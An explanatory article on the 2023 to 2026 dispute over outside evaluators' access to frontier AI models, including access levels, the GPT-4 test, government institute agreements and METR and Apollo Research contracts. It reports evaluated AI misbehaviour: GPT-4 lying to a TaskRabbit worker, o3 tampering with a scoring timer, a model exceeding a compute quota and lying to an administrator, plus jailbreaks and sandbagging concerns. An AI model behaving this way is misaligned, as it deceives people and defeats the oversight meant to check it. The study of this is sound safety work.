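# The debate over third-party evaluator access to frontier AI models, 2023 to 2025

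## What outside testers need, and the first test of GPT-4

Third-party evaluators are people or organizations outside an AI company that test its models or check its claims about their safety. From 2023 to 2025, companies, governments, academics and evaluators argued over access to frontier models, the general-purpose systems that were among the most capable of their time. They disagreed about who should be allowed to test the models, how long before release, how much of a model's inner workings testers should see, and on what legal terms. The companies had the stronger position because, at the start of the period, no law required them to give outsiders access.

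People want outside tests because of a conflict of interest. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic sells a model and also judges whether it is safe enough to sell. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, liken this to companies "grading their own homework", a practice with a poor record in other industries. They add that readers of a company's published results can rarely tell whether the company softened or withheld the bad ones.

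METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran the first well-known outside test. METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had left OpenAI partly because she thought a neutral body should develop such tests, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, tests models especially for deceptive behavior. The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American government's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

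### Model access, information and time

A company can give evaluators plenty of one kind of access and little of another. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds: what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the evaluator has.

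An evaluator with black-box access sends prompts to the model and reads the outputs. Developers can expand this access considerably without revealing the model's internals. They can show the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. They can also supply a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse harmful requests, or switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. These additions help a tester distinguish a model that cannot do something from one that refuses to.

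Grey-box access also lets an evaluator see or change the model's internals to a limited extent. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to choose each possible next word or word fragment, or may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the system, including the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) and the gradients, which show how a small change in an input or a parameter would alter the result. The evaluator can use these to search systematically for inputs that make the model fail and to look inside it for signs of abilities that its answers do not reveal.

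Each increase in access exposes the developer to more risk. Outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, and with deeper access they might reconstruct some of its parameters. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. An honest evaluator who works for several companies may still carry know-how from one to its competitor.

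Testers can learn more from the same access if they have information about the model. If they know the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, they can check whether the model failed to answer because it lacked the knowledge or because it was instructed not to. If they have read the company's internal test reports, they can look for problems where the company did not. But those reports may describe training methods that a rival could copy, weaknesses in the safeguards, or details about particular pathogens. The easiest disclosure for a company to make is a yes-or-no statement about what its internal tests found, but an evaluator cannot verify it.

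Outside testers also need time. Charnock and colleagues argue that with one to three weeks before release, evaluators mostly run the tests they already have and catch the obvious problems. They cannot design new tests, fix tests that fail for trivial reasons, or build good scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Giving them more time takes up the developer's staff hours and may delay a launch. The developer also keeps changing the model before release, so an evaluator who starts early may test a version rather different from the one the public gets.

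One kind of access can only partly make up for another. Log-probabilities give steadier results from fewer samples, which helps when testers have a short deadline. Extra documents are of little use to testers who have no time to read them, and a tester who can only send prompts can't reliably find a hidden backdoor, however much documentation they have.

### False negatives and the case against black-box testing

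Limited access tends to make a model look safer than it is. A model that carries out a dangerous task has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have it without the evaluator finding a way to bring it out. Evaluators call bringing out a model's abilities "elicitation" and a dangerous ability that a test misses a "false negative."

A tester with a usage cap and a few days may not make enough attempts to detect a dangerous capability. Suppose a model gets a dangerous step right once in a thousand independent attempts. The chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 percent, and a tester needs roughly 3,000 attempts to push it below 5 percent. The public will make far more attempts than the tester in the first hours after release. More attempts don't solve every problem, because companies train models to refuse some tasks or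 to deny that they can do them. Barnes pointed this out in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, and considered fine-tuning the main way to get past it. Hurried testers can also overstate a danger, but a false negative is the error that allows a dangerous model to be released.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) turned such worries into a general argument. A language model has too many possible inputs to search, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter and misses rare failures or planted backdoors. The auditor also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. With access to gradients, an auditor can compute which change to a prompt brings the model closer to failure. The paper notes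 that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 came from researchers who had used this technique on an openly available model and then tried the resulting prompts on the closed ones.

Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the tendency to pander to the user. An auditor wants to know whether a model answers differently once users reveal that they are conservative or liberal. The auditor can look for pandering in conversations using prompts alone, but finding none proves little. Access to the model's activations lets the auditor train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the difference at all. This is better evidence, though a weak classifier could miss a difference that is there, and Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are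 imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that the results show how the system behaves in use, the methods work on any kind of model, and the risks are lower than with deeper access. A company whose customers will only ever send prompts might well conclude that testers need nothing more. Casper and colleagues answer that weights can leak, that some companies sell fine-tuning to customers, and that a small number of harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training.

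The 2024 paper seems to be right that a tester with more tools finds more. It is harder to say how much more a tester would find on a frontier model. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026, so the evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Three of the paper's authors also worked at Apollo Research, which stood to gain from deeper access. The paper does take the security objection seriously. Its proposals include an interface that runs the auditor's methods while the weights stay on the company's servers, secure rooms on company premises, and confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors. It acknowledges that nobody yet knew how to build an interface that was both flexible and secure enough.

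### The 2023 test of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month for red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave. More than 50 experts contributed before the model's release on March 14, 2023. ARC Evals joined the program to test whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, meaning acquire money and computing power and set up copies of itself without human help.

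OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks, and the card describes how ARC Evals tested GPT-4. ARC Evals placed the model in a loop in which it wrote a command, a program executed the command, and the result went back to the model. The model could also write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself. The testers asked whether such a program, running on a rented server with a little money, could make more money and make more copies of itself. They broke the question into tasks, including running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

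The TaskRabbit task produced the best-known episode. GPT-4 asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the solution.

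The model had more help than this account suggests. ARC Evals had no good way to connect it to the internet, so a person acted as its browser, clicking and describing pages on the model's instructions. Barnes explained that testers also sometimes had the model generate several options and picked the most promising, or corrected facts it had made up. Because they could not fine-tune the model, they tried to identify the mistakes that further training would remove, fixed those by hand, and checked whether a deeper failure of reasoning remained. This errs on the right side for a safety test, since it credits the model with abilities it might soon have, but it relies on a tester's guess about what training could fix instead of a measurement.

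Even with this help, GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself. In phishing, for instance, it took the right steps in the wrong order, sending the email before building the fake website. OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet capable of autonomous replication.

OpenAI was open about how little this settled. ARC Evals had access to several early versions but not the final one, which had a longer context (it could take in more text at once) and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that these gains were relevant to some of the factors that had limited the earlier versions. It wrote that a "reliable judgement" of the released model would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but it released the model anyway. OpenAI dates its own adversarial testing of the launch version to March 10, four days before release, which suggests that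 an outsider had little time to repeat the work without delaying the launch.

The negative finding seems to have held up. Before the release, the team had forecast how quickly the public would elicit abilities that the test had missed. Barnes later told Filan, in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that the surprises were at the low end of those forecasts. She also said that GPT-4 was weak enough at these tasks for the team to draw a reasonable conclusion from such a limited test, given some assumptions. A model closer to the threshold would not have left that margin for error.

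Anthropic gave the team early access to Claude in the same period. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, wrote that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since, although many people in AI safety believed it routinely got access to new models.

In May 2024 METR rejected the role of auditor that others had assigned to it, saying that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude and that it had never meant to claim so. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. Nobody formally expected the results to inform the decision to release. A non-disclosure agreement covered everything, and METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. The public knows about the gaps in the GPT-4 test because OpenAI chose to publish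 them. Barnes told Filan that METR could ask a company for permission to publish afterwards, but that no one should rely on METR for oversight until evaluators had guaranteed access and the freedom to disclose something about the results.

Connor Leahy, who heads the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that evaluators risked losing access if they criticized the companies. Barnes did not really dispute this, and said it would be better if governments required developers to grant access. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said that because companies still give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

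### Invited and uninvited testing

For the GPT-4 test, OpenAI invited the testers, gave them the model before release and set the terms. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside scrutiny relies instead on public information and on products that anyone can use. An academic or a hobbyist opens an account, tries to break the model and publishes the results without asking the company.

Uninvited research avoids some of the constraints that METR described. The company does not choose the question and has no contract that lets it withhold the answer, and many more people can take part. Longpre argues in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that wide participation matters because general-purpose systems can fail in more ways than any internal team can cover, however good. But the work starts after release, when people may already have been harmed. Researchers also test the product with its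 safeguards on, which can hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may keep their samples too small for firm conclusions.

Invited and uninvited evaluators also differ in their legal position. An invited evaluator has permission to test the model and negotiates for an earlier start, deeper access and the right to publish. An uninvited researcher may break a company's terms of use just by trying to make the model misbehave, and so wants an assurance that the company will not sue or close the account. Longpre asks for this protection, as did participants in a workshop described in *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). The safe harbor proposal of March 2024 concerned these uninvited researchers, while the government institutes, METR and Apollo Research spent the following years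 negotiating over invitations.

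## Government institutes and the promise of early access

The British government was the first to get a promise of early access from the leading AI companies, though it had not yet worked out what kind of access it needed. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), all three agreed to let a new task force of British officials test their latest models before release. In June Sunak told a technology conference in London that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes."

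The public wording was looser than the agreement that TIME describes. Taken literally, it allowed a company to give "priority" access by moving British researchers to the front of the queue for a product already on sale. Sunak's staff had negotiated the phrase with the companies without settling any of the technical details, and after the speech they were still trying to work out what it meant.

### Weights, logs and harmless viruses

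Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With the weights, they would have had white-box access and could perhaps have run the models on government computers secure enough for questions about nuclear secrets or biological weapons. The companies refused. They regarded the weights as their most valuable property and had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. They also expected that if one government got the weights, others would ask for them too, including undemocratic ones.

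Officials soon realized that the government could run its planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted that they should never have made it. They concluded that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them, because the testers could do nothing without access.

When testers used a chat interface, the models stayed on the companies' computers. Employees could watch the tests, and some researchers feared they could also adjust the models to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the government's tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers agreed to keep classified information out of their prompts.

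They asked about harmless stand-ins instead. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model that can give detailed advice about a harmless virus "can do the same thing for the dangerous virus." That is reasonable for general laboratory skill, but a stand-in is less useful for testing whether the model knows facts specific to the dangerous virus or whether its safeguards would block a question about it. The promise about logs also had a weakness, because a tester working on a company's servers has no obvious way to check what the company records.

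### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Sunak turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). It had £100 million of public money, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart (US AISI). On the summit's last day, ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies and divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, backed a statement on testing. In the UK government press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called this a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models together before and after release.

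The statement, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023), is the chair's summary of a meeting. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They acknowledged that the risks of new models should be assessed before and after deployment, and that developers have a responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing" themselves. The governments planned to invest in testing and to share results where they could do so safely.

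The text does not commit any company to give UK AISI a model. It sets no window or level of access, and it leaves open what happens if a test finds a danger. Britain made the most concrete promise, which was that UK AISI would have its evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models.

One clause weakens the British claim. In it, governments recognized a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries," working with other governments "as appropriate." Most of the companies present were American, so the clause, read literally, gives the United States the main responsibility for outside tests of their models and makes Britain a partner. The next lines preserve the right of governments to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries, which would cover Britain, but they put no duty on the developer.

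Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said at the time that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability." Amodei welcomed the new institute and looked forward to "partnering closely" with it. His published remarks did not mention access before release.

### The dispute of April 2024

The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that the companies had also complained that it was unclear how long the tests would take and what would follow from them. An open-ended test could delay a release, and a company that didn't know what would follow from a bad result couldn't tell whether UK AISI could block its launch. Legally, the results were only advisory, because UK AISI had no power to stop a release.

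In April Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access to a model before release. OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models and had not let the institute test them, according to four people close to the matter. Anthropic had released its latest models in March without such a test.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction. He said Meta's "principal relationship" was with US AISI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement" and said the company was working with UK AISI on how to do it.

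Critics accused the companies of breaking a promise. In an online forum, one commentator objected that nobody had produced the promise, and that Sunak had an incentive to overstate what he had won. Another replied that many people working on AI policy, including some at UK AISI, believed the companies had made such a promise, and that any company that knew this should have corrected them. A third pointed out that correcting the record would have meant contradicting the prime minister during negotiations. One participant also reported that people at UK AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic had said privately that Politico's story was "very wrong" and that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early.

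The UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) mentions pre-deployment tests on one frontier model. The Chancellor had announced these tests in that year's Budget. The report also describes "real engagement" from the leading companies on pre-deployment testing, with more to follow "in due course." It does not name the model or the companies.

Later evidence mostly supports Politico on which tests had taken place. By January 2025, TIME had named three frontier models that UK AISI tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Of these, only Gemini Ultra had been released by April 2024. The private denials may still have been accurate if another company had by then started sharing an unreleased model. Outsiders cannot check this because companies keep information about unreleased models secret.

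The charge of broken promises is harder to judge. As far as the public record shows, Meta had joined only the Bletchley statement, and Clegg's answer fits that statement's wording fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic had been at Downing Street. If their chief executives agreed to what TIME describes, releasing a model untested went against the spirit of the deal and perhaps its terms, which nobody has published.

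### The American agreements and the joint tests

In August 2024 US AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before deployment. That October the Biden administration directed the institute, in a national-security memorandum, to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. The institute had far less money than its British counterpart, but the US government had jurisdiction over the companies. TIME wrote in January 2025 that the American institute might be better placed to secure access for itself alone "should it come to that."

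At first the two institutes worked together, testing the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, which followed in December. The Claude model did better than any other they had tested at the kind of software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research. The testers also found that they could "routinely" get around its built-in safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training.

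The finding about safeguards was not unusual. UK AISI says it tested models already on sale in April 2024 and found them vulnerable to even basic jailbreaks. Anthropic released its model despite the finding about its safeguards, which shows how little a result obliged a company to do. UK AISI often did not publish its results or say whether a company had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Two people with knowledge of its Gemini Ultra test told TIME that the test had found no significant risks beyond those already known.

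Irving said UK AISI could identify dangers but could not certify that a model was safe, because "the science of evaluations is not strong enough" to rule out every risk. He thought some of the experiments that would give more confidence could only take place inside the companies, at least with the access the institute then had. The institute lacked the equipment and expertise to examine model weights, though Irving said it would ask for the weights again "more intensely" if it needed them. Early access could also be short, as it was for UK AISI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

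Anthropic and UK AISI took part in a trial of a method that lets a developer and a tester run an evaluation without having to trust each other with the model or the test questions. The method uses a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer's hardware whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer sends in an encrypted model and the tester sends in encrypted questions. The enclave decrypts both, runs a program that the two sides have approved, and releases only the results they agreed to share. Before sending anything, each side can check a cryptographic record of the software the enclave is running.

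With such an enclave, a tester would no longer have to take a company's word that it kept no logs, and the company would not have to hand over its weights. But an enclave can't lengthen a short access window, and the tester would still need a way to confirm that the company later releases the same model.

### Voluntary access in 2026

UK AISI had tested 16 models by November 2024, most of them already public. Officials said promised legislation would make it easier to work with more companies (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). The Labour Party had won that year's election with a pledge of "binding regulation" for the few companies building the most powerful models. In 2026 the institute still depended on the companies' consent.

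The public could not easily find out how much access that consent had led to. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests or receives, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange. But in September, when the government needed to show that companies still cooperated, a spokesperson volunteered that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

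The spokesperson was responding to a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company released to approved partners on September 1. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organizations did get access. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist in general. The loss of access mattered because UK AISI had done useful work on earlier versions. In April, it found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

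Anthropic did not explain the decision at first. American export restrictions were an obvious possible explanation, since Washington had temporarily cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 in June, but eWeek pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that UK AISI had still been allowed to test that model.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the episode a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI had more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expected similar episodes because he thought the US government increasingly treated its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British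 strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious." The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed the episode on Britain's regulation of online speech.

McBride's reading soon gained support. On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior American official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official also said the request was made "because they're American companies." Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 had said that the model was available only to a set of American organizations and that the company would work with the government on widening access,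 so Anthropic had probably been following Washington's wishes. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two new GPT-6 models, which the companies had launched on September 22.

The White House dropped the request within weeks, according to an October 11 Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). On the day of his speech, the AI Security Institute announced plans to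 develop technical standards with the industry. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

UK AISI did test Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2. The model's system card has a section on the tests, according to Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

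## METR and Apollo Research: short windows, secrecy terms and funding

METR and Apollo Research had less leverage than the government institutes because they lacked government backing. For most of their pre-release work in 2024 and 2025, the developer decided how long they could test a model and what they could publish.

### How long the testers had

Between September 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI gave METR access windows of about one to two weeks. METR received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that METR's work lasted 15 days but gave no figure for Apollo.

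| Models | Evaluator | Time | Access | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini (September 2024) | METR | About 10 days | Use of the models inside METR's own agent software | No confident upper bound on ability |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | Access began one week before release | An earlier version | Not the version the public got |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days | Earlier versions and some of OpenAI's internal results | Simple agent software; outputs might not reveal a model that hides its ability |
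| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | Apollo Research | No figure given | Early versions and launch candidates | Some behavior might need study through the models' internal reasoning |

METR's test of o1-preview shows how a short window limits what a tester can conclude. OpenAI had trained o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini to reason at length before answering, which made them a new kind of model for outside testers. METR ran both models in its agent scaffolds on two sets of tasks, one for general autonomy and one for AI research and development. It found that they did not exceed the best public model it had tested, but added that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities."

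METR based the second half of that finding on several observations. The models reasoned and planned well, a small amount of work on the scaffold raised their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. Suppose a model completes 30 tasks out of 100, and half of its 70 failures come from trivial faults, such as writing a command in the wrong format. Repairing those faults could raise the score to as high as 65. METR's scores therefore gave a minimum for the models' ability but not the maximum, which a company needs to know if it promises extra safeguards once a model crosses a danger threshold.

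Ten days is enough to run existing tests. But METR's scaffolds suited the models it already knew, and it had to watch a new kind of model to learn how that model failed. If that takes weeks, any warning may come after the release. When METR tested o1 later that year, it had access to an earlier version, but not to the released o1 or the more expensive o1-pro.

### The dispute over o3

In April 2025, days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. People familiar with the work said some testers had less than a week, compared with about six months for GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

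METR made its own complaint when o3 was released. It said it had evaluated the model in "a relatively short time" and only with simple agent scaffolds, and that it expected higher scores with more effort, as reported in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It also wrote that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough by itself to manage risk.

METR had fifteen days to test o3, which was longer than it had for o1-preview and longer than the "less than a week" in the Financial Times report, though the newspaper was describing some testers, including OpenAI's own staff. The comparison with GPT-4 makes the earlier period look slightly better than it was, because outside testers had months to work on that model but METR's team never got the final version. Still, automation can't easily make up for the loss of months if testers need that time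 to work out what to automate.

Developers' deadlines do not explain every shallow test. In June 2025, METR evaluated Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involved, and it spent about one workday on elicitation for each model, less than for some earlier models. An evaluator with a small staff also has to ration its time. But the weights of these models are public, so anyone who doubts the results can repeat the tests and spend longer on them.

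Even in its short test of o3, METR found that the model had a "time horizon" of about an hour and a half, above the trend of earlier models. This means o3 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person about that long. METR also caught o3 "reward hacking," or cheating on the scoring, in about 1 percent of all attempts. In one task, which was to make a computation run faster on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time.

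Apollo gave the models a goal, strongly nudged them to follow it, and tested whether they would deceive anyone to achieve it. In one test, a model had only 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent job, and was told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500 and, when a system administrator asked about the unusual usage, falsely said it had stayed within the limit. In another, o3 promised, in exchange for administrator rights, not to use a certain tool, and then used it. Apollo thought such scheming was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm but could cause smaller harms without proper monitoring. For example, a model might mislead its user about a mistake, resulting in faulty code.

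These results made METR's remaining doubt more serious, because a model that cheats to raise its score might also "sandbag," or deliberately score low to hide its ability. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but sandbagging would not necessarily show there. According to OpenAI's summary, detecting it reliably would probably require analyzing the models' internal reasoning, and strong assurances might also require testing during development. More days with the same access would have helped METR repair its scaffolds, but not determine whether o3 was sandbagging.

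### The assurance checklist for GPT-5

METR got deeper access for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In its *Progress Report* (2025), the nonprofit called the evaluation a "big step forward" and credited two additions. First, it used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review turned up many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Second, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist," and the company's answers made METR more confident that its measurements and the monitoring results were not misleading.

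The second addition supports the first, because a chain of thought is useful evidence only if the developer has not trained the model to write harmless-looking reasoning. Outsiders can't tell from the reasoning itself, which would look harmless if such training had succeeded, so they have to ask the company.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows why the history of a model's training matters here. OpenAI had trained the model on tasks it could not complete, such as coding jobs with no network access, and rewarded it for admitting failure. On OpenAI's coding test, the rate of deception fell from 47 percent for o3 to 17 percent for GPT-5's reasoning version. The rates fell even further when OpenAI removed tools or images that a task depended on. This is good news if the training made the model more honest, but less so if the model learned which kinds of deception OpenAI could detect. An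 outsider would need to know what OpenAI trained on to tell which happened.

A checklist is limited because the company answers it. METR could compare OpenAI's answers with what it saw in the model, but it could not inspect OpenAI's training systems to verify them. Still, the answers create a record, and making a false statement to an evaluator is riskier for a company than saying nothing.

### What the contracts allowed

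Evaluators who receive confidential information usually sign a non-disclosure agreement. The developer may also have a right to review the evaluator's report before publication. This right may be limited to removing trade secrets, or it may be broad enough to let the developer block the report. METR had no right to publish in its 2023 pilots, so even a broad right of review left it better off.

METR described such an agreement in unusual detail in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. METR could freely publish whatever depended only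 on public information, but OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on anything else. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol depended partly on private information. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. When METR counted each detected cheat as a failure, the time horizon was about 11 hours. Counting the cheats as successes raised it beyond 270 hours, far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not trust any of these estimates. It based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If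 OpenAI had kept those scores confidential, it could apparently have blocked a conclusion that relied on them.

Deeper access under such a contract may therefore improve an evaluator's judgement, but the more that judgement relies on confidential information from the company, the more of it the company can suppress.

METR still called the arrangement "an excellent step forward." It thought it reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks, and valuable for them to be able to share technical details in confidence. It also wanted to try out the practical side of outside testing before adding the friction of formal oversight. This is sensible for a pilot, but the informal understanding has worked only when OpenAI had little reason to break it, since METR found that the model did not cross OpenAI's critical threshold. It would be harder to uphold if METR found the opposite just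 before a launch.

Anthropic tried a different arrangement in October 2025, asking METR to criticize its argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared drafts both with and without the passages it meant to remove. METR could then give the public an outside opinion on whether the removals were appropriate, although the public still could not read the missing text. Anthropic also told METR how much more computing power had gone into one model than the last, which was relevant to its claim that the new models resembled the old ones.

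### Money, credits and dependence

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but it does accept model access and tokens, the units of text used to measure model use, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. METR also uses these for its research and engineering, so a company that withdrew them could affect more than one evaluation. Apollo Research started in 2023 with philanthropic grants, including from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of work on AI risk.

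Payment from a developer can also cause problems, as it did at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that tracks progress in AI. In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that it kept unpublished so that companies could not train on them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of them, when earlier models had solved about 2 percent. Epoch revised its paper at about the same time to disclose that OpenAI had supported the project.

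In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. It also emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems for independent checks.

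None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The released version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI's earlier result came from a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, and on a partly different set of problems. The secrecy clause damaged trust more than the payment alone would have. If the contributors had known about OpenAI's money, they might have accepted it, and readers who knew could have discounted the December result accordingly.

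METR avoids that conflict by refusing payment, but it still needs access. Of the 15 entries on its list of evaluation reports, 12 describe work in partnership with a developer. The other three concern Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator that wants to be invited to test the next model has a reason to soften its tone, choose a less awkward question or drop a complaint, and it may do so without noticing. The warnings by Connor Leahy and Lawrence Chan about staying in the companies' favor apply to unpaid evaluators as much as to paid ones.

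METR's published record is some evidence against serious bias. METR complained about how little time it had to test o3, reported the cheating, and told readers that OpenAI could have blocked its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI kept inviting it back after the first two. But critical publications can't rule out this kind of bias, which would mainly affect which questions METR asked and which reports it published. They do make it unlikely that companies drop an evaluator over just any criticism.

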